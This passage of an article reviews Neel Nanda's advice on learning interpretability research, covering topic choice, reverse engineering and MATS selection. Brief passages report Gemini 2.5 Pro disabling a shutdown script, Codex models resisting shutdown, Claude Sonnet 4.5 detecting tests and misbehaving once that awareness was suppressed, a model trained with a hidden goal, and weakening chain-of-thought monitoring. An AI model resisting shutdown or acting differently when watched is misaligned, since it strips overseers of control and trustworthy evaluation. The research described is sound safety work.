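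He advises building a paper on one to three claims, because readers won't remember more than a few sentences. The paper should give evidence for each claim and explain why it matters. He suggests settling the claims first, then writing, in order, the abstract, a bullet-point outline, the introduction and figures, and the full text. The outline is often the best stage to get feedback, since it is still easy to change. More people read the abstract than any other part, so he would spend much more time per word on it. He warns everyone to expect that, after weeks or months of thinking about nothing else, they will overestimate what readers already know.

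### Lines of work to avoid

Novelty starts to matter once the learner wants to publish. Newcomers who catch up by reading old papers often choose topics that experienced researchers have left. Nanda calls these topics fads. They are popular for a year or so, then fall out of favour after researchers make some progress and run into limitations.

One of them is the study of toy models trained on artificial tasks. Nanda includes his own work on grokking, in which a small network suddenly switches from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. He thinks researchers have established that toy models are sometimes interpretable, and doubts that more detailed findings about them will carry over to real models.

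Another is finding circuits, the small sets of attention heads and layers that carry out a task. A well-known paper explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Nanda objects that finding a circuit rarely led to further progress, because its parts often had no clear meaning of their own. He still considers activation patching useful, but he thinks a new circuit paper now has to reveal something deeper about the model.

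The most controversial item on his list is incremental work on sparse autoencoders, such as small improvements to the technique or papers that apply it to one more task. Nanda's team had done such work itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, measuring how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations with few active units. The researchers couldn't interpret the scores because they didn't know how much error was acceptable. They learned more from testing their prediction that a probe built on an autoencoder would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction mostly turned out to be false. Autoencoders did help to discover things nobody had been looking for, such as units that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. Nanda therefore recommends them for exploring a mystery, but advises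 against starting a project just to see what they do on some task.

### What he recommends instead

Nanda prefers projects on strange or worrying behaviour in current models, and projects that test whether interpretability helps with a real task. He also thinks the field neglects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied these in a MATS project he helped supervise. They found that a reasoning model and the base model it came from mostly predicted the same next word. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model was also decent at reconsidering once someone supplied "Wait", so perhaps its main shortcoming was not doing so at the right times. To test this, the researchers let the base model write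 and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should go back. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

His team also advises trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its chain of thought and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it, one to finish its maths problems and one to allow the shutdown. After the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They never needed to examine its activations. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same clarification, so the explanation may not cover every model.

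Nanda also recommends studying model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular property, such as a secret goal. Three months after the guide, his team was warier, saying that projects on model organisms needed an especially convincing purpose because the models' quirks may not appear in real systems. They remain good for practice, since learners can check their findings against the property the model was trained to have.

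One of his favourite examples is an auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who didn't know the goal competed to find it, some with interpretability tools and some without. Interpretability teams came first and third, and a black-box team came second. This result is weaker evidence than Nanda suggests when he calls it a bit ambiguous. Even if the two interpretability teams had taken the top two places, it would have meant little, because luck alone would produce that outcome a third of the time. His team also later pointed out that the competitors received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents obviously came from the suspicious training, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

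Later work removes that shortcut. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing its training data. This is better evidence that interpretability can help with auditing than the race between three teams. It doesn't show that each description is accurate, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that the describing model can invent thoughts the audited model never had.

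### Is full reverse engineering doomed?

Nanda's choice of topics depends partly on his view of ambitious reverse engineering, the attempt to explain all or most of a model's computation. He used to be very excited about it, but in 2025 he called the complete version "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure that drives important behaviour, along with a very long tail of niche heuristics. Researchers can mostly ignore the tail for practical purposes, but not if they want guarantees.

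In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues took a milder position. They called reverse engineering one bet among several and admitted that it might work with more time and investment. They listed obstacles, such as autoencoders' remaining errors and the tendency of other parts of a model to compensate when a researcher disables one. They also gave an example in which partial understanding was enough. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at detecting tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, made from a single pair of prompts, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda's team acknowledged that the vector itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, but doubted that it had.

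Replying to the statement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that asking how research will be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Rohin Shah, Nanda's colleague at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from more incremental work. Ngo's examples are people whose curiosity led to important discoveries, so a beginner can't learn from them how often that happens. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow curiosity alone, but expects too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it.

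In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI (2025) defended the ambitious programme by pointing to increasingly simple circuits that accurately describe what a model does, including some from his own work on models with few connections. These results count against calling the research so far "doomed", but they don't address the doubt Nanda's team has about whether anyone can build frontier models with so few connections at an acceptable cost.

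*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different complaint, which bears on Nanda's advice about baselines. It argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods at practical tasks, the projects that survive will be the ones that improved a score, whether or not anyone understood the model better. Nanda's team had partly anticipated this. It considers baselines crucial for a new method, but lets a project about understanding prove itself by making a surprising prediction that turns out to be true. The project on "Wait" is an example. A beginner who remembers only the advice to beat the system prompt could still put scores ahead of understanding.

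A year after Nanda's team, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically focused on fully understanding neural networks, and now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change supports Nanda's advice about which problems to choose, and probably improves the job prospects of people who follow it. It is weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, because Lindsey mainly stresses how urgently safety work needs interpretability. His team was also already working in a way that Nanda's team admired in 2025, so the two groups didn't reach their conclusions entirely independently.

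One of Lindsey's reasons counts against part of Nanda's advice. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and OpenAI found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought is still a quick first step, but the approach that explained Gemini's behaviour in 2025 may miss more in later models, which makes skill with activations more valuable.

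Goodfire's work is the most direct challenge to Nanda's pessimism. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each run, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

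If these results hold up, they weaken Nanda's objection to circuits, because researchers could build circuits from parts with clear meanings. They do less to weaken the case against complete reverse engineering. Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it is unrelated to any given neuron. Tigges and colleagues also found that stronger activations matter more and can be described more precisely. This is close to Nanda's picture of a legible structure with a messy tail, and anyone seeking guarantees would still have to explain that tail.

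The practical comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) matters more for a beginner's choice of tools. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons without training anything, by looking at what activated each neuron and what it added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. A learner with labels should therefore still start with a probe, but one without labels can try the model's own neurons before using an autoencoder.

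## Finding a mentor, applying to MATS, and how readers responded

Newcomers take a long time to develop the judgement needed to choose a topic and to know when to drop it. Nanda points out that this judgement takes very little time to use, so an experienced researcher can easily use it to help someone else. When he started supervising, he was surprised at how much difference a weekly check-in made. At the MATS fellowship, he meets each pair of researchers for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over a 12-week project.

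A mentor can give a beginner a good first idea, help them choose the next experiment, and tell them which earlier papers and baselines matter. Mentors also look for flaws that the learner is too close to the project to see, and notice when the learner lacks something they didn't know was a skill. Nanda thinks one of the most valuable things he does is press people to leave a direction that isn't working. In a MATS survey of its winter 2023–24 participants, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme.

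### Getting a researcher's attention

Nanda says the best credential is public research, because it proves that a person can carry out a project. A blog post is enough to start. He thinks people overestimate how good a project has to be for a preprint or a workshop paper. Conference papers are harder, and he warns that their reviewing is noisy.

Public work also makes it easier to approach a possible mentor by email. Nanda recommends writing to a paper's first author, who usually did most of the work, rather than the famous academic listed last. First authors get fewer emails and have more time, and even someone who joined his team six months ago can teach a newcomer a lot. Many people instead write to the most prominent researcher they know of, which Nanda considers a bad plan. He tells everyone who asks him for mentorship to apply to MATS.

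He advises senders to assume that the reader may stop at any point, so they should put the most impressive facts about themselves in the first sentence or two and any long explanation in a linked document. He told 80,000 Hours that he often answers an email if he can do so within a minute, but has a high bar for anything slower. It also helps to start with a small question. For example, a learner could say that they repeated a paper's probe on a newer model, link to the results, and ask whether the author expected it to fail on negated sentences. Chatbots have made it easy to sound familiar with someone's work, so an experiment that builds on it is more convincing than praise. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also recommends emailing researchers about their papers, and not taking it personally when they are too busy to reply.

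Collaborators are much easier to find than mentors. Nanda suggests looking for them through local AI safety groups, conferences, and the field's Slack and Discord channels. Two beginners can check each other's code and question each other's results, though they can't give each other an expert's research taste.

### What employers look for

Nanda describes hiring as a bet made with little information. Every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit, so managers rely on evidence that is hard to fake. They look for research taste, good experimental design, knowledge of the field, scepticism towards one's own results, productivity and engineering skill. A record of finished projects is the best evidence for most of these.

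Productivity is very hard to judge in an interview, so a reference can matter a lot. Nanda thinks most references are useless because referees exaggerate so much, especially in the United States, except when the hiring manager knows and trusts the referee. This is one of his reasons for recommending programmes like MATS. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow with no doctorate and no first-author papers at top conferences advises people with a weak CV to spend their time at MATS on the project, to earn a good reference from their mentor, and to apply for jobs later.

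Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. The engineering he has in mind is navigating a large codebase, designing complex software and writing code that others can maintain, not writing quick experiments in a notebook, which he expects AI to automate sooner. The guide's curriculum doesn't teach these skills, and Nanda admits he has no great advice on learning them beyond working in larger codebases and programming alongside someone more experienced. Contributing to an open-source library might be a good way to start, because it gives practice in a shared codebase and leaves a public record. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a meaningful contribution of this kind interests him more than membership of a particular lab.

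### Whether to do a PhD

Nanda warns readers that he is biased about PhDs, because he thinks his own career would have been much less successful if he had tried to get one. The best arguments he has heard for a PhD are that it gives people the freedom to spend years on a topic no company would fund, and teaches them to set their own research agenda. His main counterargument is that a student could spend the same four to six years gaining experience in an industry lab. He adds that the pay is generally terrible, the pressure to publish discourages people from admitting the limits of their work, and a bad supervisor can make a student miserable.

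Nanda concludes that mentorship matters more than the choice between university and industry, because supervisors and managers vary so much. He suggests speaking privately to a potential supervisor's students, and choosing someone who has time for them over someone famous. He also advises students to look at their other options at least every six months and be willing to leave, because if the purpose of a PhD is to learn, there is no reason to expect that the best time to stop is graduation.

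Nanda's own career is weak evidence against getting a doctorate. He told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, because he joined a tiny field just before it grew. People who do that, he said, can quickly become some of the field's most experienced researchers without being exceptionally good. Someone who enters now has to compete with everyone who has joined since.

### Nanda's MATS stream

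Nanda's call for applicants in August 2025 resembles a compressed version of the guide, with a competition added:

| Phase | Length | People | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | About 12 hours, 20 at most, plus up to 2 for a summary | Anyone | Investigate a problem and write it up |
| Preparation | 3 weeks, part-time and online | About 32 | Study and do mini-projects with other participants |
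| Sprint | 2 weeks, full-time and online | The same people | Do a research project in pairs |
| Research | 12 weeks, in Berkeley | About 8 | Write a paper in pairs, with weekly supervision |

Preparation and the sprint make up a five-week "exploration phase", and who continues depends largely on the sprint. The next round had the same five-week phase, with about 32 places, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

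The application task requires choosing a problem and writing up the result, two skills that the guide postpones. Nanda makes this easier by supplying a long list of problems and letting people study for as long as they like before starting the timed task. A reader could therefore finish the month of basics and several mini-projects, then treat the application as one more mini-project.

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new and clearly explains a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. He also looks for good decisions, technical skill, scepticism and pragmatism. By this standard, an applicant who finds that a truth probe fails on negated sentences, and works out why, should do better than one who only reports 97% accuracy. The method can be simple, as in his advice on topics.

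Applicants may use language models for anything, because Nanda wants to know how well they would do with the tools they would use in practice, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless chatbot output. He acknowledges that applying to the programme takes a lot of time, that some people find the competition in the exploration phase very stressful, and that participants have to organise most of their own learning.

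### How MATS selects other fellows

Nanda has long chosen people differently from other MATS mentors. In a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024), he explained that he relied heavily on a work task to decide whom to admit. His process was still separate in summer 2026, when MATS began to review most other applications centrally. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places that summer, an acceptance rate of 5.5%.

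For the Winter 2027 cohort, which starts on 19 January, MATS first asked for two essays and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical-track applicants who passed this stage took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, then applied to particular mentors, who could add their own interviews and tests.

A fellow who got into the previous cohort describes an earlier version of the taste test in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. Applicants had to come up with hypotheses about a fictional scenario involving AI and decide which follow-ups to prioritise. The fellow thought the test was meant to check whether people could reason well without becoming overconfident or relying on irrelevant details. Nanda wants learners to practise these skills in mini-projects, so his exercises might be good preparation, although the fellow didn't think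 applicants could do much to prepare.

MATS checked whether the test works in *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, using data on 393 applicants from summer 2026. When an applicant ranked by at least one mentor was compared with one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on the written application did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so they seem to measure different things. If they are independent and roughly bell-shaped, combining them would raise the figure to about 68%.

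Even this modest result may be inflated, because mentors may have taken the scores into account when they ranked applicants. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the test. They scored as high on average as the applicants in the top grade, but mentors ranked only three of them, so mentors probably knew how applicants had done. The flagged applicants' high scores also suggest that chatbots are good at this kind of exercise.

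A mentor's ranking is only a guess about how well someone will do research. MATS (2026) compared application data with mentors' later evaluations and found that the data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in those evaluations, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no correlation with the evaluations in three cohorts. This may be partly because most admitted people had high scores, which leaves little variation to compare. The finding doesn't contradict Nanda's point about engineering, because a short coding test measures something different from the ability to work in a large codebase.

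A rejection is therefore weak evidence about a person's ability. The fellow from the previous cohort did badly on the coding test and was rejected by eight of nine mentors' streams, but received an offer from the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team. Their CV listed no machine learning experience, though they had written one paper on automated planning and two on mathematics. MATS explicitly invites technical researchers like them if they can show strong reasoning and research potential.

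The fellow thinks they got the interview mainly because of an essay on a research idea. For such essays, they recommend proposing something original rather than a follow-up that a paper already suggests. Nanda tells beginners to do nearly the opposite and borrow ideas from papers, but as a way to practise. A learner can practise running experiments by extending someone else's paper, but this may not show a mentor that they can choose good experiments.

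### What the outcomes say about the method

Nanda says that five of the eight scholars in one 2025 cohort of his stream arrived with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability and were doing fantastically. He also says that recent scholars have all published at a top machine learning conference. He reports that, of about 50 people he has mentored, seven do interpretability research at frontier AI companies and two lead teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

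These results show that some people can learn the field very quickly, but not how much of that speed comes from the method, because the programme takes only a few people, after a research task and then a two-week sprint. Suppose 640 people apply, and 5% of them, or 32, could write a good paper without help. If selection worked perfectly, the final eight would all come from these 32, and all eight would publish even if the programme taught them nothing. This is an extreme case, since real selection is much less accurate, but Nanda gives no figures for similar people who trained another way.

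The five scholars were new to the subfield but may have had research experience elsewhere. They also had Nanda to choose between their ideas and find their mistakes, so their success reflects both the exercises in the guide and his supervision, which someone following the guide alone doesn't get.

The best evidence of how useful the program is to people who don't reach the research phase is participants' own opinion. The median participant says the exploration phase was 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Only about a quarter go on to the research phase, so their ratings alone can't explain that median. But all the participants had competed for a place, and they had to guess how useful the alternative would have been. More concretely, five people in the same 2025 cohort who left after the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it,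 and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

MATS's data also include 23 of Nanda's trainees who went through the central process in summer 2026. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 13 of them (57%) were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 19% of everyone who reached the final stage of the empirical track. Fourteen of the 23 had fallen below the cut-off for their written applications, and mentors still ranked eight of these. This could mean that Nanda finds, or trains, good researchers whom a conventional application undervalues. But the ranking mentor may have been Nanda himself, and MATS warns against reading much into such a small sample.

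### How readers responded

The guide received a handful of friendly comments on LessWrong, several of them mainly thanking Nanda or adding a resource. One commenter posted a map of other training programmes, including Pivotal and LASR Labs. No commenter disputed the plan as a whole.

One recent graduate asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks comparing AI safety fields before learning the basics of any of them. Nanda replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to explore. He gave the example of MATS applicants who are new to the field and spend a weekend on a small project. He expects this to teach them more about whether they want to do this work than a lot of reading would. The graduate recognised the problem and said they had often followed links from one piece of career advice to the next without starting anything.

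A weekend project can show whether somebody enjoys interpretability, but Nanda conceded that trying things is less helpful for judging whether the field is the best place to reduce risks from AI. For that question, he said it is worth understanding the key recent papers in each field. The guide itself suggests that people motivated by safety look at more neglected areas, such as AI control, which develops ways to use models safely even if they are misaligned.

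Another reader asked how a beginner can tell, before running experiments, whether an unexplored question is interesting or has an obvious answer. Nanda said this was a matter of research taste and recommended not caring about it at first. That works for throwaway projects, but it doesn't help someone who is about to spend three months on a paper. They could ask the first author of a related paper, who may well be able to answer in a minute.

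The same reader asked whether "mechanistic" work has to include causal evidence. Nanda doesn't require it in his definition, but he cares a lot about rigour and called causal interventions one powerful form of it.

The most substantial disagreement was about computing power. One reader agreed that beginners should avoid projects that need a lot of it, because mistakes become expensive and experiments run so slowly that there is time for only a few. But the reader pointed out that work such as fine-tuning a model across several graphics processors builds skills that employers in industry badly want. Nanda's account of why his team rejects people supports this objection. His advice seems right for the first few months, but a learner who wants an industry job probably shouldn't follow it much longer.

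Very few people have written about using the guide. *August Recap 2025* (Montoya, 2025) describes a data scientist's plan for moving into AI safety, which drew on Nanda's earlier introduction to the field and included ARENA and a short MATS-style sprint. Montoya posted it the day after the new guide's date, so it is evidence of Nanda's influence but not a test of the plan in the new guide. In *Fellowship experience* (2025), a research fellow regretted spending the two weeks before a project resting instead of learning basics such as activation patching, and mentioned Nanda's list of resources. This supports learning the essentials before starting a project and suggests that some people might need less than a month to learn them.

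Only one writer explicitly set out to follow the new guide, and kept brief anonymous notes titled *Neel Nanda's tutorial*. This learner already knew the mathematics, found a paper on the theory of transformer circuits too complicated, and coded a small transformer using Nanda's template. The notes stop at a list of the four essential techniques, before the first mini-project.
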